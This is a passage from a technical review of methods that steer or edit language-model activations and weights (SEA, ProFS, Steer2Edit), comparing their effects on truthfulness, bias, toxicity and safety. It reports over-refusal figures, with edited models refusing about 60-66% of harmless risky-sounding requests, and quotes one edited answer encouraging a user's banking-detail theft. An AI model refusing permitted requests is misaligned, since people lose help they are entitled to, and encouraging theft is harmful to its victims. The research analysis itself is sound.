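| DoLa | 32.97 | 60.84 | – | 5.60 |
| ICD | 37.87 | 57.77 | – | 9.67 |

SEA had the highest MC1 score, but DoLa and ICD had higher MC2 scores. SEA's largest MC1 gain was 2.45 points, or 20 of the 817 questions. The 3.67% slowdown that the paper's introduction reports alongside this gain is for the four-layer version, which gained 1.35 points. The 21-layer version was 21% slower than the unedited model and slightly slower than ITI.

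When the model wrote its own answers, the 21-layer edit raised the share that were truthful from 47.36% to 50.67% but lowered the share that were informative from 69.40% to 68.05%, so the combined score barely changed. The four-layer edit raised both shares.

The test was also not entirely separate from the fitting. Qiu and colleagues computed the projections from another data set, but they chose K and the number of layers by two-fold cross-validation on TruthfulQA.

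The gains were much smaller on the other five models. MC1 rose by 0.1 points (a single question) on Llama 2-70B, 0.3 on Llama 2-13B and Gemma-2B, 0.6 on Mistral-7B and 0.8 on Gemma-7B. MC2 fell by 0.1 points on the two larger Llama models.

### Which parts of the method matter

Qiu and colleagues also tested altered versions of SEA on Llama 2-7B-Chat.

| Version | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full SEA, 21 layers | 39.41 | 57.15 |
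| No edit | 36.96 | 54.68 |
| Preferred projection only | 26.56 | 53.32 |
| Dispreferred projection only | 34.88 | 52.61 |
| Plain average of the two projections | 35.86 | 54.01 |
| Preferred and dispreferred roles reversed | 35.13 | 53.38 |
| Last three layers only | 38.43 | 55.77 |
| First three layers only | 36.23 | 54.56 |
| Activations averaged over all tokens | 36.96 | 54.55 |

Each projection made the model worse when used alone. The preferred projection did more harm, probably because it discards at least half of the 4,096 dimensions in every edited layer. It can keep at most 2,000 directions because it is computed from 2,000 examples. The other projection restores most of what the preferred one drops.

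The reversed edit lowered MC1 by 1.83 points, which suggests that the labels matter and that not just any change to the model would produce the gain. Several other versions also lowered the score, so editing random directions would have been a useful further check.

The plain average is a less informative comparison. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it did badly because averaging disrupts the correlations between activations. But averaging also halves the component along every direction that the plain sum would leave unchanged, so it weakens the whole MLP output. A fairer test would have added the projections without the rescaling. That version would be linear, and it would show whether the method needs the rescaling.

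SEA also works only with last-token activations. When Qiu and colleagues averaged over all tokens, the MC1 gain disappeared, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues found that averaging preserved more of the model's general ability in their method. The difference may be due to the texts. SEA's examples have long prompts and short answers, so an average mostly reflects the prompt, which is the same in both examples of a pair.

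In tests on the last one to five layers, scores rose until K reached about 99.5% and then fell. Above that point, the top sets include more and more weak directions, many of which are probably noise.

With only 25 pairs, linear SEA slightly improved MC1, and the non-linear versions slightly improved accuracy on BBQ, the bias test. More examples generally helped, up to 2,000 for truthfulness and 1,500 for bias.

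### Editing through a non-linear function

Positive and negative examples from HaluEval form partly separate clusters in plots of the activations, but those from BBQ overlap more. For bias, Qiu and colleagues therefore also apply SEA to transformed activations. They put every coordinate through a feature function φ, edit the result with projections fitted in the same transformed space, and then convert it back. They tried three functions:

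- **Squared exponential:** exp(−z²/2α²) is close to 1 when z is near zero and close to 0 when z is large in either direction. The edit therefore responds to the size of a coordinate and not to its sign.
- **Hyperbolic tangent (tanh):** this squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1, so extreme values count for less.
- **Exponential linear unit (ELU):** this leaves positive values alone and squeezes negative ones into the range from −α to 0.

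An edited value can't be converted back if it falls outside the range of φ, as 1.2 does for tanh, so SEA first moves it to the nearest valid value. Qiu and colleagues call the resulting mapping a pseudo-inverse and acknowledge that it loses information.

The squared exponential has a more basic problem. It gives 3 and −3 the same feature value, so no inverse can recover the sign. The paper's inverse formula, −2α² log y for a feature value y, also lacks the square root needed to recover the size, so it returns z² instead of the original coordinate z. With α = 1, a coordinate of −3 comes back as 9 even if the projections change nothing. The later rescaling might correct the overall size but not the lost signs. Some of this version's effect may therefore come from the conversion rather than the preference data. Running the conversion without the projections would test this, but Qiu and colleagues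 don't report doing so.

### Bias: a large gain from the non-linear version

The BBQ test used 5,246 questions whose context determines the answer. Qiu and colleagues fitted the edits on 1,000 pairs from other BBQ questions. The table gives their results for Llama 2-7B-Chat. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the accuracy among answers other than "unknown". Choosing at random between the remaining two options would give 50%.

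| Method | Accuracy | "Unknown" answers | Bias score | Accuracy without "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.02% | 19.6% | 5.8% | 53.5% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 44.72% | 27.0% | 4.3% | 61.3% |
| Linear SEA | 43.80% | 18.5% | 6.1% | 53.7% |
| SEA, ELU | 46.57% | 14.3% | 8.1% | 54.3% |
| SEA, tanh | 48.06% | 11.3% | 7.3% | 54.2% |
| SEA, squared exponential | 56.17% | 8.1% | 2.0% | 61.1% |

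Linear SEA made almost no difference. The ELU and tanh versions raised accuracy mainly by making the model answer "unknown" less often, and their bias scores got worse. Only the squared-exponential version clearly improved the model's choice between the other two options, and it also improved the bias score.

LoRA fine-tuning matched that version when the model gave an answer other than "unknown", but it made the model answer "unknown" more often. The test prompt may have encouraged this by telling the model to choose "unknown" when it lacks information, even though these questions always supply enough. Because of the extra "unknown" answers, LoRA seems to have barely worked if judged only by overall accuracy.

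SEA reduced the share of "unknown" answers from 19.6% in the unedited model to 8.1%. Qiu and colleagues give the starting figure as 27%, which is the figure for LoRA. In their own breakdown, accuracy on disability questions stayed at 53% with the squared exponential, although they say that SEA helped with every type of bias. LoRA did better than SEA in five of the eleven categories. Accuracy rose most on gender identity, from 8% to 29%, and on questions that combine race with socioeconomic status, from 46% to 63%.

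The non-linear edit helped all six models, though by very different amounts.

| Model | No edit | Linear SEA | Best non-linear SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 43.0% | 43.8% | 56.2% |
| Llama 2-13B | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.6% |
| Llama 2-70B | 45.8% | 45.9% | 58.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 44.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 44.4% | 44.2% | 48.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 94.8% | 95.7% |

Qiu and colleagues chose the feature function separately for each model. The squared exponential worked best on four models, tanh on Llama 2-70B, and ELU on Gemma-2B, so anyone applying the method to a new model would have to search for the best function again.

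Some of the effect carried over to CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotypical sentences than to matched alternatives. An unbiased model would do so half the time. Llama 2-7B-Chat did so 64.16% of the time before editing, 64.10% with linear SEA and 57.96% with the non-linear version. The non-linear edit lowered the rate for race from 53.15% to 45.47%, slightly overshooting 50%, and raised the rate for age from 75.82% to 78.02%.

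A single edit did not work well for both truthfulness and bias. When Qiu and colleagues pooled the examples for the two goals, the linear edit lowered MC1 to 36.84, just below the unedited model, and raised BBQ accuracy only to 43.17%. The pooled non-linear edit kept most of the BBQ gain, at 54.44%, but raised MC1 only to 37.09.

### What the edits cost

Qiu and colleagues checked six other abilities of Llama 2-7B-Chat. HellaSwag tests common sense, Natural Questions tests factual recall, and MathQA and GSM8K test mathematics.

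| Test | No edit | Linear, truthfulness | Linear, bias | Non-linear, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.78 | 57.08 | 57.78 | 51.93 |
| Natural Questions | 22.83 | 22.16 | 22.74 | 14.90 |
| GSM8K | 22.44 | 22.67 | 21.91 | 20.92 |
| MathQA | 31.69 | 31.36 | 31.62 | 30.05 |
| MMLU | 46.45 | 46.75 | 46.35 | 45.30 |
| ToxiGen | 51.17 | 49.60 | 52.55 | 56.38 |

The linear edits did little harm, but the one for bias brought little improvement. The non-linear edit lowered the model's score by 7.9 points on Natural Questions, about a third of its correct answers, and by 5.9 points on HellaSwag. The loss didn't come from editing a large part of the model, because the edit changed only the last two layers. Losing the sign of each coordinate could account for some of the loss.

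This version of ToxiGen is multiple-choice, so the non-linear edit's higher score doesn't show that the model wrote less toxic text. Qiu and colleagues don't report perplexity, and they base their claim that SEA preserves fluency on two sample answers.

### How SEA fares in later comparisons

In September 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues compared SEA with their method, IDEEA, which chooses among several steering vectors according to the input. They fitted every direction on half of the TruthfulQA questions and tested on the rest. The table gives the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. For IDEEA, it shows the one of its two versions with the higher average gain.

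| Model | No edit | ITI | CAA | SEA | IDEEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 56.7% | 50.9% | 75.7% | 87.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 75.2% | 74.7% | 83.5% | 79.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.7% | 81.0% | 77.0% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3-8B | 68.9% | 68.1% | 70.4% | 72.7% | 81.5% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 58.5% | 77.0% | 69.4% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 27.9% | 46.3% | 29.4% | 27.1% | 57.2% |

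Among the existing methods, SEA had the largest average relative gain, at 17.4%, compared with 16.2% for ITI. The new method, IDEEA, gained 34.2%. More than half of SEA's average gain came from Llama 2-7B. On that model, SEA cut refusals such as "I have no comment" from 36.5% of answers to 7.6%, which means much of the gain came from answering more questions.

This effect is far larger than the one Qiu and colleagues found when they tested written answers from a Llama 2 chat model of the same size. Fitting on TruthfulQA questions rather than HaluEval probably helped. The implementations may also differ, since Wang and colleagues describe SEA as editing the residual stream, not the MLP outputs.

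SEA did less well on other tasks with Llama 3-8B. When Wang and colleagues tried to turn left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones, SEA succeeded 12.4% of the time, compared with 12.0% for the unedited model and 45.6% for CAA. On toxic prompts, SEA raised the share of safe responses from 74.0% to 78.7%, about the same as ITI (79.1%).

The non-linear version also made answers less helpful in a safety test. *SafeSteer* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) applied the squared-exponential edit to Llama 2-7B-Chat on harmful prompts. The helpfulness score fell from 3.10 to 2.71 on prompts about child abuse and from 3.29 to 2.77 on hate speech. CAA did worse, scoring 1.91 and 1.96. The paper's own method, which adds a difference of means to the attention outputs, scored 3.16 and 3.46.

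SEA was weakest when the aim was to add something new to the text. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tried to make Gemma 2-9B express chosen emotions while staying fluent and on task. The model scored 23.2 out of 100 without steering, 24.8 with SEA and 78.9 with CAA. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, at most 2% of replies steered with SEA expressed the chosen concept.

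One reason may be that Xenos and colleagues used a single middle or late layer for each model, while Qiu and colleagues usually edited several of the last layers. The result is also consistent with the mathematics. An activation for a request to describe a trip to the shops may have almost no component along an "anger" direction. Adding a vector can supply that component, but SEA can at most double what is already there.

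## Removing a subspace and writing the edit into the weights

An edit that only removes directions from a layer's output can be built into the layer's weights with a single multiplication, so the model needs no extra step when it runs. Uppaal and colleagues do this in ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), which made GPT-2 less toxic than DPO did, even though DPO used four times as much data. ProFS finds the main directions in which toxic and non-toxic activations differ, but it makes almost no use of which of the two people prefer. Steer2Edit, a later method, uses that information and spreads its weight edits over selected attention heads and neurons.

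### Why the edit costs nothing at run time

The MLP in each layer ends with a matrix W, which turns a vector a of neuron values into the MLP's output, Wa. Let P be the projection onto the directions to remove. Projecting the output at every token gives the same result as projecting the matrix once:

(I − P)(Wa) = ((I − P)W)a

The new matrix is the same size as the old one, so the edit takes no extra time or memory. But an operator can no longer adjust the edit's strength between requests without swapping weights.

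When the layer also adds a fixed bias vector, as GPT-2's MLPs do, the bias must be projected too for the identity to hold. The published ProFS formula changes only the matrix, so a constant component along the removed directions may remain in GPT-2's output. Attention heads and unedited layers can still write to those directions in the residual stream.

Each column of W is the vector that one neuron contributes. A projection removes a toxic direction from every column, so no combination of columns can produce it. Deleting the most toxic columns would be simpler, but *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the 500 most toxic vectors lowered the toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.08 on GPT-2 medium and 0.04 on Qwen3-0.6B. The paper attributes this to the remaining columns, which can still combine to produce a toxic direction.

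A projection leaves an activation unchanged if the activation has no component in the removed directions. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) proves this for a related edit that takes its directions from gradients. Few real activations will have exactly zero component in them, so the side effects depend on what else the model encodes along the removed directions.

### How ProFS finds the directions

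ProFS computes a separate projection for each layer it edits:

1. It records the activations for both texts in every pair and stacks the differences h₋(i) − h₊(i) as the rows of a matrix T₀.
2. It computes μ₊, the mean activation of the non-toxic texts, and removes that direction from every row: T = T₀(I − μ₊μ₊ᵀ/‖μ₊‖²). Uppaal and colleagues call this step centring, although it removes a direction and does not subtract a mean.
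3. It takes the SVD of T. The first k right singular vectors, v₁ to vₖ, are the perpendicular directions that account for most of the rows' total squared length.
4. It sets P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₖvₖᵀ and replaces W with (I − P)W.

Uppaal and colleagues examine what a direction encodes by listing the tokens whose output embeddings match it best. An output embedding is the vector that the model compares with its final activation to score a token. In layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, the mean direction μ₊ matches commas, "and" and "the". The first two singular vectors match swear words and words such as "damn" and "stupid". The third matches "disclaimer" and "Opinion", and the fourth matches "nation" and "globalization".

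These lists suggest removing two directions, the number used for GPT-2. Uppaal and colleagues remove ten for the larger models. A statistical method usually suggested two or three, and they chose the final number by cross-validation. If the larger models resemble GPT-2, some of the ten directions probably encode topics as well as toxicity.

The edit's effect also depends on the choice of layers. Editing layers 15 to 24 of GPT-2 medium reduced toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8%, but editing layers 1 to 10 raised it to 74.6%. Editing all 24 layers left toxicity nearly unchanged at 49.8% and raised perplexity from 29.7 to 46.3.

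### The model behind the method

Uppaal and colleagues justify the procedure with a factor model, which treats each activation as a sum of a few components. For pair i, with the signs converted,

h₋(i) = a₋(i)μ + Bf(i) + B̃f̃(i) + u₋(i)

h₊(i) = a₊(i)μ + B̃f̃(i) + u₊(i)

The vector μ represents common words, and a₋(i) and a₊(i) are the amounts of it in each text. The columns of B are the toxic directions, and f(i) gives the amount of each. B̃f̃(i) is the context that the two texts share, and the u terms are noise.

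Subtraction cancels the context, and centring removes μ. Stacking what remains gives

T = FB*ᵀ + G

where the rows of F are the f(i), B* is B without its component along μ, and G is the remaining noise. If G were zero, the first k singular vectors would span the columns of B* exactly. With noise, the error in the estimated projection satisfies

‖P − P_B*‖ ≤ Cₖ‖G‖ / σₖ(FB*ᵀ)

Here P_B* is the true projection, Cₖ is a constant, ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and σₖ is the kth singular value. The error is small when the weakest toxic direction is much stronger than the noise.

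For one toxic direction and independent Gaussian noise, the bound is roughly proportional to 1/√N + 1/√D, where N is the number of pairs and D is the number of coordinates. GPT-2 medium has 1,024 coordinates, so going from 50 to 500 pairs more than halves the bound.

Real pairs fit the model less well. Poorly matched pairs leave some context behind after subtraction. The two sides also come from different sources, so any consistent difference in style between Wikipedia and the manipulated language model's text would look like signal. More data would not fix this, because ProFS would just remove the difference more reliably.

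### What happens without centring

A small example shows what centring does. Suppose the first coordinate encodes common words, the second swearing and the third a topic, and that μ₊ lies along the first. Four pairs give these differences:

(3, 2, 0), (−3, 2, 1), (3, 2, 0), (−3, 2, −1)

The squared entries add up to 36 for common words, 16 for swearing and 2 for the topic, and the products of different coordinates sum to zero. Without centring, the first singular vector is therefore the common-word axis, even though toxic and non-toxic texts don't differ along it on average. Centring removes that axis, so the first singular vector becomes the swearing axis.

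When Uppaal and colleagues left out the centring step, GPT-2 wrote gibberish, which lowered its toxicity to 9.9%. Perplexity rose to 94.9, compared with 32.5 for the full method. The full method continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", while the version without centring turned the fox into an "urchin" with an invented Latin name. After "Bloody Sunday", the version without centring produced repeated fragments of code. Uppaal and colleagues report that μ₊ almost coincides with the first singular vector of the uncentred matrix, so without centring, one of the edit's two directions probably removed common words.

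### The link to preference training

ProFS uses the same kind of data as DPO, and Uppaal and colleagues argue that it resembles a single DPO step with less noise. Their argument uses a simplified model that predicts one token:

1. For one pair, the DPO loss is −log σ(β[r₊ − r₋]), where σ is the logistic function, β is a setting, and r₊ and r₋ are the log-ratios between the trained model's probability and the frozen copy's for each answer. At the start, the two models are identical and both ratios are zero. The gradient is then −(β/2)(∇log π(y₊) − ∇log π(y₋)), where π(y) is the probability of answer y.
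2. The simplified model gives token y the probability exp(w_yᵀWh)/Z. Here w_y is the token's output embedding, W is the weight matrix that DPO trains, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. The derivative of w_yᵀWh with respect to W is w_yhᵀ. Leaving out Z and averaging over N pairs gives

−(β/2N) Σ (w₊(i)h₊(i)ᵀ − w₋(i)h₋(i)ᵀ)

4. Each term is a difference between the two activations, weighted by the output embeddings of the tokens that follow. Under the factor model, the sum contains the toxic directions B mixed with common words, context and noise. DPO averages the noise away over many pairs, whereas ProFS uses the SVD to pick out the strongest directions.

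(Uppaal and colleagues omit the factor of 1/2, which affects only the size of the step.)

Leaving out Z is a substantial simplification. The terms from Z cancel only when both answers follow exactly the same context, so that h₊ = h₋ = h. In that case the gradient contains (w₊ − w₋)hᵀ, which is a difference of output embeddings, not of activations. *MetaSteer* (2026) analyses this case and concludes that DPO acts locally like steering along that difference. ProFS's differences of activations matter only after the two answers have diverged, where the terms from Z do not cancel and the formula is an approximation.

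The derivation also places the toxic directions on the right of the gradient, which corresponds to the input side of W. Removing them there would give W(I − P), but ProFS uses (I − P)W, which acts on the layer's output. The two could still agree in practice, because the main ProFS directions match the output embeddings of swear words, which appear on the left of the gradient.

Uppaal and colleagues tested the link on GPT-2 by computing the first DPO gradient G for each layer and measuring ‖PG‖/‖G‖, the share of the gradient's length that lies in the ProFS subspace. The share was well above that of a random matrix, particularly in later layers, and it grew as they increased the number of pairs from 8 to 128. The highest share was about 0.45, while chance would give roughly 0.04 for two directions out of 1,024. That is only a fifth of the gradient's squared length, so even the first step lies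 mostly outside the subspace.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) supports the idea that differences between the answers dominate the start of DPO. It examines 1,000 preference pairs on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The gradients from tokens that both answers share cancel, and more than 90% of the gradient's entries are close to zero. In ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, 4–20% of the entries are close to zero.

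None of this shows that full DPO training reaches the same result as ProFS. Training takes many steps, and the gradient changes after each one. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a more general correspondence between weight changes and activation changes, but warns that the correspondence may fail when the changes are large. ProFS makes a large change because it removes the chosen directions completely.

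### Toxicity compared with DPO

For the main comparison, Uppaal and colleagues fitted ProFS on 500 pairs and trained DPO on 2,000. They used the 1,199 hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. The table lists toxicity, then perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | No edit | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0% / 29.7 | 36.4% / 29.9 | 26.8% / 32.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5% / 7.5 | 36.4% / 7.5 | 30.4% / 8.0 |
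| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.5% / 8.2 | 24.0% / 8.4 | 26.0% / 8.8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5% / 14.7 | 45.3% / 14.4 | 43.5% / 13.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3% / 13.2 | 43.7% / 14.0 | 37.4% / 14.5 |

ProFS did better than DPO on four of the five models. DPO did better on Mistral-SFT, a version of Mistral already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and neither method achieved much on OPT. On the four larger models, ProFS changed average accuracy on seven standard tests by about one point or less. (For Mistral 7B, the published averages imply a loss of 0.6 points, but the individual test scores imply 1.1.)

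ProFS's advantage over DPO is greatest when data is scarce. With 50 pairs, ProFS reduced GPT-2's toxicity to 30.6%, while DPO left it at 47.4%. With 500 pairs, ProFS took 16 seconds and DPO took 187. Using more than 500 pairs helped DPO little. Toxicity was 37.6% with either 500 or 1,000 pairs and 36.4% with 2,000.

In this comparison, however, ProFS reduced fluency more than DPO did, raising GPT-2's perplexity by 2.8 compared with 0.2. Uppaal and colleagues tuned the number of directions and the layers for ProFS but ran DPO with default settings and early stopping. A stronger DPO run with the same loss of fluency as ProFS might have closed some of the gap in results.

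Uppaal and colleagues also used a larger model to measure the fluency of GPT-2's own output. ProFS raised perplexity only from 18.5 to 19.0. DExperts cut toxicity to 13.9% but raised output perplexity to 26.4.

### Broader preferences

Uppaal and colleagues also fitted ProFS to 500 pairs from HH-Golden, where the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones in many ways at once. GPT-4o mini scored answers from the edited and original Mistral 7B. The ProFS model won 78.2% of the comparisons, and a model trained with DPO on the same number of pairs won 74.1%.

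Both methods clearly beat the original, but the gap between them is small and the figures have no error bars. Uppaal and colleagues validate the judge by noting that it agreed with the labels on 93.2% of the training pairs. That test is fairly easy because GPT-4 had written the preferred answers, and it doesn't show that the judge can reliably choose between two answers from versions of Mistral.

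On PKU-Safe RLHF, ProFS won between 56% (mental manipulation) and 88% (cybersecurity) of comparisons with the original model. An answer could win even if it encouraged the user to cause harm. In one winning answer, to a question about stealing colleagues' banking details with a fake website, the edited model replied that "you can certainly try, and you'll probably succeed", then warned that the user would probably get caught.

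### Why flipped labels hardly matter

The right singular vectors of T are the eigenvectors of TᵀT, which equals the sum of tᵢtᵢᵀ over the rows tᵢ. Swapping the labels of a pair changes tᵢ to −tᵢ. Since (−tᵢ)(−tᵢ)ᵀ = tᵢtᵢᵀ, the swap changes neither TᵀT nor the directions of its eigenvectors.

Swapping the labels of the last two pairs in the earlier example changes the differences to

(3, 2, 0), (−3, 2, 1), (−3, −2, 0), (3, −2, 1)

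The centred ProFS direction is still the swearing direction, but the mean of the differences changes from (0, 2, 0) to (0, 0, 0.5). A steering vector fitted to these labels would therefore affect the topic, not swearing.

The invariance is exact only if the centring direction stays fixed, and ProFS computes that direction from the texts labelled non-toxic. Uppaal and colleagues found that the toxic and non-toxic means are almost parallel, so the labels make little difference. They tested this on GPT-2 with 500 pairs:

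| Labels flipped | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.6% | 26.8% |
| 10% | 42.1% | 26.5% |
| 30% | 45.8% | 26.8% |
| 50% | 51.4% | 28.2% |

When half the labels are flipped, they contain no information about which text is toxic, so DPO understandably fails. ProFS still works because it relies on the pairing of the texts and assumes that the main difference between them is something to remove.

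This is useful when annotators make mistakes and a text either has the unwanted trait or lacks it. Toxicity roughly fits that description, and the factor model is built on this assumption, since only the toxic text contains the term Bf(i). Setting that component to zero then makes a toxic activation resemble a non-toxic one.

ProFS produces almost the same edit when the labels are swapped, which is a weakness when people care which end of a scale the model is on. On Braun's pairs about money now or money later, for example, people who want a patient model and people who want an impatient one would choose opposite labels but get nearly the same edit. It would make the model less sensitive to the distinction, and the effect on its choices would depend on where zero lies. A similar problem arises when people disagree. If half of them really prefer blunt answers, ProFS still removes the axis,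 as if their votes were noise. LEACE also erases a distinction without moving the model toward a chosen end, but it needs correct labels to find the distinction.

### Checking what a direction encodes

The SVD doesn't separate undesirable differences from other differences, so another method has to. Duan and colleagues found this to be a problem in many layers when they applied the ProFS procedure to 500 pairs on Qwen3-0.6B and examined the first direction in each layer. In layers 21 and 22 that direction matched swear words, but in the last layer it matched "Conference" and "Broadcasting". ProFS edits every layer from a middle one upward, so it would remove the last layer's direction too.

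The GLOSS method collects candidate directions from all layers and ranks them by how many of their best-matching tokens appear on a list of bad words. It combines the highest-ranked candidates into a single subspace and projects every layer's MLP output matrix away from it. A single subspace can work across layers because all layers write to the same residual stream. On six models, GLOSS produced less toxic text than ProFS, and both did substantially better than DPO.

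The word list restores some of the information about which side is bad, although a classifier could do the same. A list of swear words will probably favour directions for crude vocabulary over those for politely worded abuse.

### Steer2Edit: a small edit for each component

There are closed-form ways to change weights other than projection. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) describes how to convert steering vectors into weight updates that users can add, subtract and combine. In *Steer2Edit* (2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues derive separate edits for each attention head's output matrix and each MLP neuron's output vector. For every layer, they start with one difference of means v for the attention output and another for the MLP output.

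For each component, with weights W, they look for a rank-one change, which is a column vector times a row vector:

ΔW = λukᵀ

*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves that a change of this form to an attention value or output matrix shifts the residual stream along one fixed direction, whatever the text. Rank-one changes to the query and key matrices, which control where attention looks, shift it in directions that depend on the context. Sun and colleagues edit only matrices that write to the residual stream, and they choose the three parts of the change in order:

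1. **Output direction, u.** The edit should change the output only along v. The change in output is λu(kᵀh), so u must be v̂, which is v scaled to length one.
2. **Input direction, k.** The component already contributes vᵀWh along v for input h. Sun and colleagues want the edit to be strongest on the inputs where this contribution is strongest, so they maximise the correlation between the two. Choosing k proportional to Wᵀv makes them exactly proportional, which gives a perfect correlation. They scale this vector to length one as well.
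3. **Size, λ.** Each component gets a score g, the cosine of the angle between v and its average output. The sizes maximise the sum of gλ over all components, minus a penalty ρ(α|λ| + (1 − α)λ²/2) for each one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

Components with weak scores therefore get no edit. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, the threshold is 0.16, so a score of 0.1 gives λ = 0, a score of 0.2 gives λ = 1, and a score of −0.18 gives λ = −0.5.

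Substituting the three parts shows how the method relates to ProFS. The edited weights are

(I + c v̂v̂ᵀ)W, where c = λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖

A c of −1 removes the direction v̂, as ProFS would with k = 1. Positive values strengthen it, and values between −1 and 0 weaken it. Steer2Edit strengthens components that on average point toward the preferred side and weakens those that point away, so the average output of every edited component moves toward the preferred side. Reversing all the labels would change the sign of v and every g, and the edit would push the other way.

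### How Steer2Edit compares at equal ability

Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three steering methods, including CAA, while holding performance on unrelated tasks roughly equal. They report that it beat the best of the three on average by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. This is more informative than comparing single settings, because any steering method can achieve more at a higher strength if damage to unrelated tasks is ignored.

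The safety tests measured how often a model refused harmful requests disguised by two automated attacks. The table gives this refusal rate, then average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. For methods other than Steer2Edit, it shows the setting with accuracy closest to Steer2Edit's, except for ITI and AUSteer, where it shows the setting Sun and colleagues chose as the best trade-off. AUSteer rescales individual activation coordinates.

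| Model | No edit | Other methods | Steer2Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | 49.9% / 35.5% | ITI 70.5% / 27.2%; AUSteer 77.2% / 30.2% | 88.2% / 28.0% |
| Llama 2-70B-Chat | 66.6% / 51.8% | Steering 79.4% / 37.9% | 97.0% / 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9% / 76.6% | Steering 85.4% / 76.0% | 98.2% / 76.0% |

The result for Qwen is the clearest because accuracy was the same after either edit and had barely changed. On the 70B Llama model, Steer2Edit produced a high refusal rate but also lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 48.3% to 26.9%.

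Because a model that refuses everything would also score well on safety, Sun and colleagues tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on harmless requests that sound risky. The unedited model refused 60.1% of them, and the Steer2Edit version 66.4%. Ordinary steering with a similar rate of unnecessary refusals (65.8%) blocked only 60.5% of the attacks.

Sun and colleagues also searched more settings for Steer2Edit than for the main steering baselines, where they varied only the strength. For Steer2Edit, they first tried 125 combinations of three settings and then a finer grid around the best ones. They chose the settings on separate validation data, not the test questions, but a wider search still gives a method more chances to find a good trade-off.

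For safety and truthfulness, most of the edits were to a small number of attention heads, while shortening the reasoning required changing many MLP neurons. ProFS edits only MLPs, so it may miss part of the mechanism for some traits.

Without the sparsity penalty, the edit spread over all components, and Llama 3-8B-Instruct scored 0% on all three tests of general ability. Yet it scored 58.0% on the truthfulness test, compared with 53.1% for the full method and 40.3% for the original model. The truthfulness test only checks whether the model assigns a true answer a higher probability than a false one, and a broken model can apparently do well on it. The full method's gain is more credible because its average accuracy on the other tests fell only from 65.8% to 62.7%.

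Unlike ProFS, Steer2Edit depends on its labels. For the truthfulness experiment, a language model had judged which of 408 answers were true. Sun and colleagues had a second model relabel them, and the two models disagreed on 16%. With the new labels and the same settings, the truthfulness score was 50.6% and average accuracy was 66.3%. The edit improved truthfulness less than it had with the original labels, but it no longer reduced general ability.

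## When one linear map is enough

Nearly every edit so far applies the same rule to every activation, whatever the text is about. This works on average for many traits, but a vector that pushes most answers the right way can push others the wrong way. Researchers have tried curved edits and edits that choose among several vectors, with mixed results. With its default settings, one prominent method of the second kind reduced toxicity no better than a plain mean shift, though a sharper version did better at high strength.

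### What has to be true

A single map should work if three things hold:

1. The dispreferred and preferred activations form clouds of the same shape, apart from their position or their spread. If only the position differs, adding the difference of means turns one cloud into the other. If the spread differs too and both clouds are Gaussian, MiMiC does so. No affine map can turn one cluster into two.
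2. The differences within pairs point in roughly the same direction.
3. Moving an activation in that direction changes what the model writes, and not only what a probe (a linear classifier trained to detect the trait) reads from the activation.

The need for agreement between pairs follows from a short calculation. Let d be the difference h₊ − h₋ for a pair and d̄ its mean. If an edit adds v to every dispreferred activation, the mean squared distance that remains to the preferred partner is

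E‖d − v‖² = ‖v − d̄‖² + (E‖d‖² − ‖d̄‖²)

Choosing v = d̄ removes the first term. The rest is the scatter of the differences, which no single vector can remove. Some of that scatter is harmless, because paired texts also differ in ways unrelated to the preference.

Let f(h) be the model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other one, given the activation h. Adding a small shift v to h changes f by about ∇f(h)·v and changes the reading of a probe with weights w by w·v. The gradient ∇f(h) depends on the text while w is fixed, so the same v can raise the probe's reading on every prompt but raise f on some prompts and lower it on others.

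### A number that is easy to read and hard to steer

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models place numbers along a helix when doing modular arithmetic, and days of the week around a circle. A simplified helix shows how a value can be read linearly even when no single direction steers it.

Suppose a model represents the number n as

(cos 36n°, sin 36n°, n/10)

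The third coordinate gives n, so a linear probe can recover it exactly. The first two go around a circle once every ten numbers. Suppose later layers use them to compute the last digit.

To turn n into n + 1, an edit has to raise the third coordinate by 0.1 and move the activation a tenth of the way around the circle. The movement around the circle has a different direction for each last digit, and these movements cancel when averaged over all ten digits. The mean difference is therefore (0, 0, 0.1). Adding it raises the probe's reading by exactly 1 but leaves the last digit unchanged. The cosine similarity between each individual difference and the mean is only 0.16 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

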